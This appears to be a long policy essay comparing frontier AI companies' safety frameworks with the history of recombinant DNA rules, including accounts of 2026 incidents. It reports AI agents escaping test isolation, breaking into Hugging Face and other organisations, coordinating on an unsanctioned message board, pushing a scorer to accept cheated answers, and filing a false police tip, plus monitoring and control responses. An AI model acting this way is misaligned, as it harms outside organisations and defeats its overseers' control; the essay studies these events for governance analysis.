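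Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. In October 2026 it reported reaching one of them almost three months early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) on its biological weapons classifiers. Because Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, the report is decent evidence that the company worked toward the goal but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

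Outside review may be a stronger check. Version 3.0 required it only when a report covered a highly capable model and had significant redactions. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Trust request a review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in general terms. It also required the company to give the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change may protect secrets, but fewer employees can now notice what the public version leaves out.

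METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on AI research with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic had written that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. According to Zinner, METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned against that view.

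Readers learned how close the figure was only because of METR. But the policy does not let a reviewer delay a model, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some forecasts.

The remaining changes since February have been smaller. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and it is unclear whether this made the policy stricter. The threshold now covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Version 3.4, still the latest in mid-November, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Under the old policy, Anthropic had only been assessing this risk, and it stopped mentioning it in version 3.0.

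### OpenAI starts another rewrite

OpenAI's framework has faced its hardest test over cyberattacks. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite the framework, weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It also had early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs. The company also paused some of its frontier training, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala).

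On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework and said the rating required stronger safeguards. The threshold led to extra precautions, much as Anthropic's had in May 2025.

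It is less clear who inside OpenAI applies the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI loosened its oversight without changing the text of its framework.

Manipulation has also partly returned to OpenAI's safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document explaining how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to severe risks. OpenAI seems to have added manipulation because of the law, since it announced no change in its view of the risk.

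### How far familiarity explains the changes

The table lists the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column gives the most likely reason for each change, which sometimes reflects less well on the company than the official reason.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic withdraws its promise to define ASL-4 in advance | Looser | Hard to measure, perhaps pressure |
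| Mar 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter | Analysis of threats |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Looser | Hard to measure, perhaps familiarity and pressure |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Looser | Pressure |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds self-copying and hidden capabilities | Tighter | Growing capabilities |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Analysis of threats, perhaps pressure |
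| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 safeguards | Tighter | Precaution under uncertainty |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment and makes stronger security a recommendation | Looser | Pressure |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic removes its lower threshold for AI research | Looser | Hard to measure, perhaps pressure |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic removes nuclear and radiological risks | Looser | None given |
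| Feb 2026 | Anthropic adds sabotage by models | Tighter | Growing capabilities |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic adds risk reports and a roadmap | Tighter | Compensation for the dropped pause |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic lets the Trust request outside review | Tighter | Accountability |
| May 2026 | OpenAI covers manipulation in a companion document | Tighter | Law |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic requires overall acceleration for its AI research threshold | Looser | Hard to measure |
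| Jul 2026 | Anthropic shows complete risk reports to fewer staff | Looser | Secrecy |

Competition explains the most important loosenings, as the companies largely admit. The difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities explains several others. Familiarity explains little of what the companies have written down. It may have contributed to the decision on persuasion, since OpenAI had been releasing models rated "medium" without any obvious disaster, but the company did not make that argument. Familiarity may also have led Anthropic to remove nuclear and radiological risks, which it did without explanation, though the company may simply have judged a catastrophe from those sources unlikely.

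None of the changes in the table that loosened a rule followed a test showing that a hazard was smaller than the company had assumed. NIH had such evidence for some of the rules it relaxed, including those for work with E. coli K-12. Most of the companies' tests either suggested that the hazard was larger than assumed or were inconclusive.

Familiarity may affect how staff apply the frameworks more than it affects the written text. Anthropic's first policy relied on fixed tests with set pass marks, whereas its current one relies on arguments that the risk is acceptable. Arguments can account for evidence that a fixed test would miss, but they also depend more on what reviewers have come to regard as normal, which a changelog would not record.

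## 2026: incidents and the push for tighter rules

The companies had made most of these changes before the public knew of any AI model breaking into another organisation's computers without a person directing it. OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026, and Anthropic soon found several of its own. The months since are a first test of whether a visible failure makes companies tighten their rules again.

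### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off their usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and relied on an isolated network to contain them. On 8 July, AI agents running on these models began to get past that isolation and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for material that would help them with the test.

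Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and made its own public disclosure on 21 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to communicate and had spent days trying to make the test's scoring system accept cheated answers.

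The warning signs had begun almost two months earlier. By 26 May agents in training had got around limits on internet access, and one OpenAI team saw some of this happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an internal service failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents started using another route the next day.

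This looks a lot like the O-ring story, with an anomaly, a repair that seemed to work and a quick return to normal operation. But familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the people who saw the early signs may have had no agreed point at which to stop. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was, and OpenAI has since had to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

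OpenAI was also quick to reassure people. On 28 July it said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face*, 2026). In August, OpenAI's own technical report described the events of May and June.

OpenAI began containing the problem on 20 July and set out longer-lasting changes in that report. It barred high-risk research from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and extended the automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to far more training and testing. If staff receive a severe alarm and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default from June, when staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the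 break-in.

OpenAI is writing the new escalation rules into its internal incident response plan, which is separate from the public Preparedness Framework it has promised to rewrite. The company had paused some frontier work but released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Anthropic searches its records

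OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

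In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic's clean record before July showed mainly that nobody had searched thoroughly. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of the runs would have had only a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9^6) of seeing any of the six.

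The low rate may also be weak evidence of what a model does once it has internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 that access in a similar test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Internet access was then standard in its cybersecurity tests, but no longer was by late October.

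Anthropic took a more serious view of its own incidents as it studied them. On 30 July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it had named two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

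That month the company built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests off the internet by default and to check the isolation before each test. Anthropic had meanwhile paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted its cybersecurity tests and most of the paused training, though some high-risk environments remained off.

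The same post contains the clearest evidence of drift in these accounts. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. It had already tried to address the flaws in April, when it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them. That tightening came before any public failure, but it didn't cover the tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

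### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported a set of less serious cases. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had worked around restrictions on data, used a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact as "minimal".

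On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how common they were.

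Anthropic then switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The restriction is temporary, but fairly good when judged by what would have kept a rule in place, because Anthropic named the condition for lifting it in advance and the monitoring could fail to meet that condition. Its weakness is that Anthropic will judge the result.

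The company found the October cases much less severe than the July incidents. Judging new incidents against worse ones can start to shift the standard for what counts as serious. Still, the company imposed a restriction that covered every kind of internal evaluation, while its August rule on internet access had covered only cybersecurity tests.

| Incident | Main change | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
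| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Stricter isolation, more monitoring, a pause when staff cannot explain a severe alarm | First steps a day after detection, full plan in August | Lasting, with escalation rules in an internal response plan |
| Claude breaks into organisations during a partner's tests | Tests stopped, then restarted with live monitoring and rules for partners | Stopped the same day, restarted by 31 August | Temporary pause, lasting practices |
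| Claude Mythos 5 acts outside the UK institute's test | Internet access no longer standard | By 23 October | Change in the institute's practice |
| Claude takes unintended actions on websites | No live internet in internal evaluations | Announced with the report on 9 October | Temporary |

None of these measures went into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was still at its July version in mid-November.

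### Employees and executives ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

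The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that they were asking for the means to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now.

The letter came soon after the break-in, but it was mainly about AI that speeds up AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum to a summer of unsettling gains in capability. The incidents probably made the case more vivid without being the reason for it.

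In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". These people could slow their own companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had by then delayed or paused some work, "but neither is stopping".

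### Governments intervene

The strongest government action of the year came in June, before any of these incidents were public. The US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for several weeks. It also had OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided the model had similar capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

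The models' capabilities were therefore enough to make officials act without an accident. But controls on releases would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Governments responded to the incidents by looking more closely at AI companies' internal practices. After Anthropic's October report, the White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's account of the alarms in May, June and early July seems likely to matter in that case.

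The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on 4 December in a story that Reuters relayed. The EU's AI Act may not apply to the conduct that worries the Commission. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

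### The case against tighter rules

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the legislation Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending regulation to their own advantage. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits and waiting periods that might put a smaller rival out of business, and whoever is ahead when everyone slows down tends to stay ahead. The suspicion is reasonable, since the calls for a slowdown came from those in the lead, but a rule that helps the company proposing it can still prevent accidents.

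A different argument is that a law to slow the whole field would address the wrong problem, because the break-ins happened in tests that the companies had deliberately run without their normal safeguards. OpenAI found in early experiments that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and Anthropic believes that its own would have blocked the break-ins it found in July. On this view, the companies needed better-sealed test environments, which they started building within weeks.

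That is a good argument against treating the incidents as proof that public products are unsafe. It is a weaker argument for letting the companies regulate themselves, because OpenAI had tried to fix its containment in early July and resumed testing too soon. Stricter isolation also has a drawback that the companies' critics seldom mention. Anthropic points out that internet access makes a test more realistic, so a test without it may miss what a model would do outside the test.

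### Which failures worked as warnings

Between May and early July, OpenAI treated agents escaping their limits as a technical fault to fix while work continued. After an outside organisation became a victim and the public learned of it, OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, and Anthropic halted its tests within two days of the disclosure. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported in July, but those had not led to a comparable response. This fits the research on near misses, in which people often took a lucky escape as reassurance.

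OpenAI's public admission in July also led Anthropic to start looking for break-ins. Anthropic discovered its earliest known one, which had happened in January, only because of that search.

The failures did much less to restore the promises companies had weakened. Anthropic paused tests and training over the summer, but by mid-November it had not restored the general commitment to pause that it dropped in February.

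## Whether frontier AI is likely to follow the recombinant DNA path

NIH lifted most of its rules on recombinant DNA within six years, and no harm has since justified bringing them back. AI companies have also loosened some of their rules, but without finding that the hazard is small. Whether AI follows the same path depends on how far it shares the features of recombinant DNA that let biologists relax.

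### Earlier comparisons

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) asked whether Asilomar offered hope to people preparing for dangerous AI. She found that Asilomar had most of the features that seemed to make such preparation unpromising, such as a new kind of risk and few chances to learn from mistakes. The main differences were that many leading biologists were worried and were acting on immediate risks instead of ones fifteen years away.

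Both differences have since shrunk. Chief scientists at AI companies signed the 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, and AI agents have already broken into real organisations. But Grace was comparing how precautions begin, and how long they last may depend on different features.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) attributed the success of the 1974 halt to a small community that agreed on the risks. He doubted that a pause on AI would work without similar agreement. A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but even many of its signatories ignored the request.

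People also disagree about what Asilomar was. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting there in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts (Cernea Clark 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some people remember the conference as a model of responsibility, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan 2024) leans towards the last account and argues that AI companies have borrowed Asilomar's model to keep control of their own rules. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025) grants that self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but argues that it eventually breeds distrust.

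The accounts lead to different predictions. If scientists restrained themselves mainly to prevent legislation, AI companies' rules should weaken when the threat of legislation fades. Grace also found that this threat was a major motive at Asilomar, although she judged the results more favorably.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI | Likely effect on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the hazard | Same host strain for decades | New models every few months | Harder to justify loosening |
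| Testing | Worst case tried in animals | Worst case unknown | Harder to justify loosening |
| Main funder | NIH, which also issued the rules | Private investors | Looser |
| Cost of delay | Shared, because everyone stopped | Falls on whoever stops | Looser |
| Number of actors | A handful of laboratories at first | Few leaders, with followers close behind | Looser |
| Deliberate misuse | Left out of the discussion | A central concern | Tighter |
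| Visible harm | None traced to K-12 | Several known break-ins | Tighter |

### A hazard that keeps changing

E. coli K-12 came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s, and Fredrickson describes it as a stable strain that laboratories around the world came to use. Because it stayed the same organism, a finding from 1977 still applied in 1981, and results from different laboratories could be combined.

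AI models change much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These models have each held the highest score:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

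Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-4 to o1-mini was slightly larger but took 18 months.

A single score also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower in software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models given real tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of the index. So a safety finding about one model may not hold for another, even if their scores are close.

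Some lessons carry over from one model to the next, since a company often reuses its training methods and safeguards. NIH also reasoned by analogy when it relaxed the rules for hosts other than E. coli K-12. But an AI company has to reason this way with every release, and the new model is usually more capable than the last.

Michael Rogers, a journalist who covered Asilomar in 1975, was more relaxed about the speed of change. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (2023), he pointed out that genetics had proved far more complicated than anyone expected, and he thought AI would too, leaving plenty of time to prepare. He also argued that AI could cause human extinction only if it became conscious. The top score has risen by about 50 points since then, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were able to do so whether or not they were conscious.

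### Tests that can mislead

Researchers chose a worst case for the polyoma experiment, so its results were also reassuring about weaker viruses. AI companies can't reason this way about future models, because the next model is likely to be more capable than any they have tested.

Bacteria also behave the same way whether or not they are in an experiment, but an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and act more cautiously than in ordinary use. In the break-ins that Anthropic found, however, the models treated real targets as simulated ones.

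Tests can also miss abilities. A model that fails a task in testing may later succeed with better instructions, extra software or further training. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the testers could not get the model to do the task with the methods they used.

A worst-case test of an AI model can cause the accident it is meant to assess. When OpenAI tested its models without their usual safeguards, its agents got out onto the internet. OpenAI had good reason to test them that way, just as polyoma was a good choice of virus, but the virus stayed inside its laboratory.

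For these reasons, it is harder to justify loosening safety rules for AI based on evidence than it was for E. coli K-12, but companies could still loosen their rules for other reasons.

### Money, rivals and delay

Grace notes that almost all biologists had to follow the NIH Guidelines because NIH provided most of the money for the research. Frontier AI has no equivalent funder whose rules developers must follow. Investors could demand caution, but they also profit from faster releases.

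Vermeer considers the two fields more alike than Grace does, because private organisations lead both and look to public bodies for guiding principles. That description fits the gene editing of the 2010s better than the recombinant DNA research of 1975, so Grace's account is more useful for the years when NIH wrote and relaxed its rules.

Private money does not always weaken precautions. Grace found that companies followed the Guidelines more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more to spend on safety. But Berg told her that people lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products.

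Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, took part in the 2025 meeting. His *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) argues that people must debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that it is already too late to do much about AI. He somewhat overstates the point, since the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for several weeks in 2026. Still, a product that earns billions is much harder to stop than an experiment that has yet to earn anything.

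Delay also harms an AI company more than it harmed a recombinant DNA laboratory. Every laboratory observed the 1974 halt, so none fell behind, but an AI company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that high-risk research can proceed under careful controls without sacrificing progress. That is true of the 1970s, but the strictest rules lasted only a few years, and much of the progress came after NIH had relaxed them, so the case is little evidence of how much progress would be lost under decades of strict control.

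In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments discussed at Asilomar. The AI frontier also has few companies, but none stays in front for long. According to Globaia's count, which uses Epoch's data, the top score has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack skills. A company that holds back such a skill can therefore expect a similar one to be freely available within about half a year. The company will then find it easier to argue that its restrictions achieve little.

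### Misuse and visible harm

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation were involved. Leaving out weapons probably did little damage to the later safety decisions. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones.

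AI companies can't count on the same luck, because OpenAI has already given one model its highest rating for cyberattacks. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for K-12. K-12 does not become more dangerous with practice, but people may get better at misusing an AI model, so a model that did no harm in its first year could do some in its second.

Harm from AI has been easier to detect than harm from recombinant DNA would have been. Nothing would have linked a slight rise in autoimmune disease to a laboratory, whereas a computer break-in leaves records. But those records help only if someone checks them, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

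### The case for familiarity

Berg told Grace in an interview that the Guidelines "withered away" because scientists made a huge number of recombinants over several years and nothing serious happened. Something similar could happen with frontier AI, since almost all use of the models is uneventful and each release that passes without disaster makes the next one feel more routine.

People also tend to trust their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer each noticed that scientists considered their own experiments safe while doubting other people's. Robert Pollack, who had objected to Berg's experiment in 1971, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Staff at AI companies are in the same position whenever they judge their own models.

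However, AI models keep doing new things, which makes them harder to get used to. Familiarity explains few of the changes companies have made to their written frameworks. It more plausibly explains daily judgements, such as the Anthropic reviewers' habit of dismissing some automated warnings as false alarms.

### The case for competition

Competition can change a rule without years of incident-free experience. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause because of what it expected rivals to do, at a time when its safety test results were becoming less reassuring. Competition also explains why companies have kept many safeguards that let them go on selling a model but weakened promises that might have stopped them from building one.

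The two Asilomar meetings help illustrate that change. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", which asked other people to act and did not bind those who signed them. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10 percent of participants.

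AI safety frameworks began as promises like those scientists made about recombinant DNA in 1975. In February 2026, Anthropic turned several of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which are closer to requests. A regulator can hold a company to a promise about its own models, but has little to enforce when the company only says what everyone should do.

Competition doesn't explain everything, though, since Anthropic delayed training its next model in 2026 without any rule that required it.

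### The case for tighter rules

As models become more capable, companies have to carry out precautions that they once only described. Anthropic did so with its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI did so when it rated Astra "Critical". Research on enhanced pathogens is a closer parallel than research with E. coli K-12, because the pathogen experiments became more dangerous and governments brought controls back.

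Growing capability has also changed what company leaders ask for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proposed outside oversight of the most powerful models. These proposals came before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents can't have prompted them.

Vermeer suggested in 2024 that an incident might change the prospects for a pause if it made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks. The break-ins of 2026 were a mild version of such an incident, and companies responded mainly by fixing what had gone wrong. They would probably accept a rule that could stop them only after a much worse incident.

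### What a year without harm shows about the next model

Suppose that causing a certain disaster with an AI model takes ten steps, all of which the model must get right. If it gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If 100 people each try once during the model's first year, there is a 91 percent chance that all of them fail. After a year without harm, the company might conclude that its safeguards were stricter than necessary.

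It then releases model B, which gets each step right 90 percent of the time. An attempt now succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so if another 100 people try, about 35 will succeed. Model B is less than twice as reliable at each step, but an attempt with it is more than 350 times as likely to end in disaster.

If the company knows that 100 people tried during the quiet year and that it would have noticed a success, it can use the rule of three to put model A's risk below about 3 percent per attempt. It may also have learned how often people try and whether its monitoring catches them. These lessons partly apply to model B, although a more capable model may attract more attempts.

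The year's record doesn't show how reliable model B is at each step, so somebody has to test model B itself. If it got each step right 55 percent of the time, the risk per attempt would be only about 2.6 times model A's, and the earlier record would be a reasonable guide. K-12 was an easier case because the next year's bacteria would still have had a 50 percent chance at each step.

### A forecast

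If the top score on Epoch's index keeps rising by at least 10 points a year and no US law requires companies to pause, AI companies will probably keep tightening their tests, monitoring and security through the end of 2027. They will probably not restore their promises to stop even if rivals do not. The chance that both predictions come true is roughly 70 percent, a judgement based mostly on two years of behaviour by two companies.

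Two developments would change the forecast. If progress slowed to a few points a year, successive models would be similar enough that evidence about one applied to the next. AI rules would then probably loosen much as the rules on E. coli K-12 did, partly because of evidence and partly out of habit. If a frontier model clearly contributed to many deaths, binding law would become more likely than not.

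Several observations would count against the forecast or the reasoning behind it:

- A leading company promises, without a law to make it, to pause at a stated threshold whatever its rivals do. Competition would then matter less than it now appears to.
- A company removes safeguards from its most capable models and gives their clean record as the main reason. That would mean familiarity is already stronger than the written changes suggest.
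- A company says in advance what test result would justify relaxing a rule, gets that result from outside testers and finds that it still holds for the next model. Evidence-driven loosening would then be more practical for AI than the comparison with K-12 implies.
- Rivals agree to matching limits that each can check, and companies weaken their rules anyway. Something other than competition would then have to explain it.

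## Checks that could prevent premature relaxation

Competition gives AI companies a reason to loosen their safety rules even when no test supports doing so, so careful staff are unlikely to be enough to prevent it. The mildest checks only require a company to explain a change publicly. Others let outsiders test the explanation, and a few remove the company's power to decide some changes itself.

### Public notice and reasons

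California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main requirements to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

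The 30-day period in NIH's 1978 procedure came before a change, but California's comes after it. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March, too late for criticism to affect the release.

| Rule | When others learn of a change | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1978 revision | At least 30 days before the committee meets | The proposal, then a public discussion |
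| California's SB 53 | Up to 30 days after the change | New text and a justification |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | After a material change | New text and a justification |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Within five business days after the company confirms the change | The regulator gets the full text and a list of changes with reasons |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The public may see only a summary of the framework.

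SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is complying with its framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The ban makes it risky for a company to quietly ignore a published rule, but does little to stop it from rewriting the rule first. It may also discourage bold promises, since a company that promises less has less to comply with.

A company can also keep its strongest promises out of the framework it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary ones, so a change to a voluntary framework may not count as a modification under the law. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy without giving a reason. Its California compliance framework covers those weapons.

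Publishing the reasons for a policy change is still useful, though it does not reduce the competitive pressure on a company. Because Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy, readers could see that its decision to drop the pause commitment depended on a forecast about rivals.

Lawmakers loosen rules too, as New York's did with the RAISE Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original law had required a "safety and security protocol" that detailed testing procedures and named senior staff responsible for compliance. The amendment replaced it with a framework like California's, as Cooley's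 *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The aim was to bring the two states' laws closer together, and no finding about AI risk prompted the lower penalties. New York did gain an oversight office in its financial regulator, which Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes as part of the same deal.

California's maximum penalty is also $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes that in about every 26 minutes, so penalties this small may not deter a large company. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which here would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

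### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. But it is right about the timing, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

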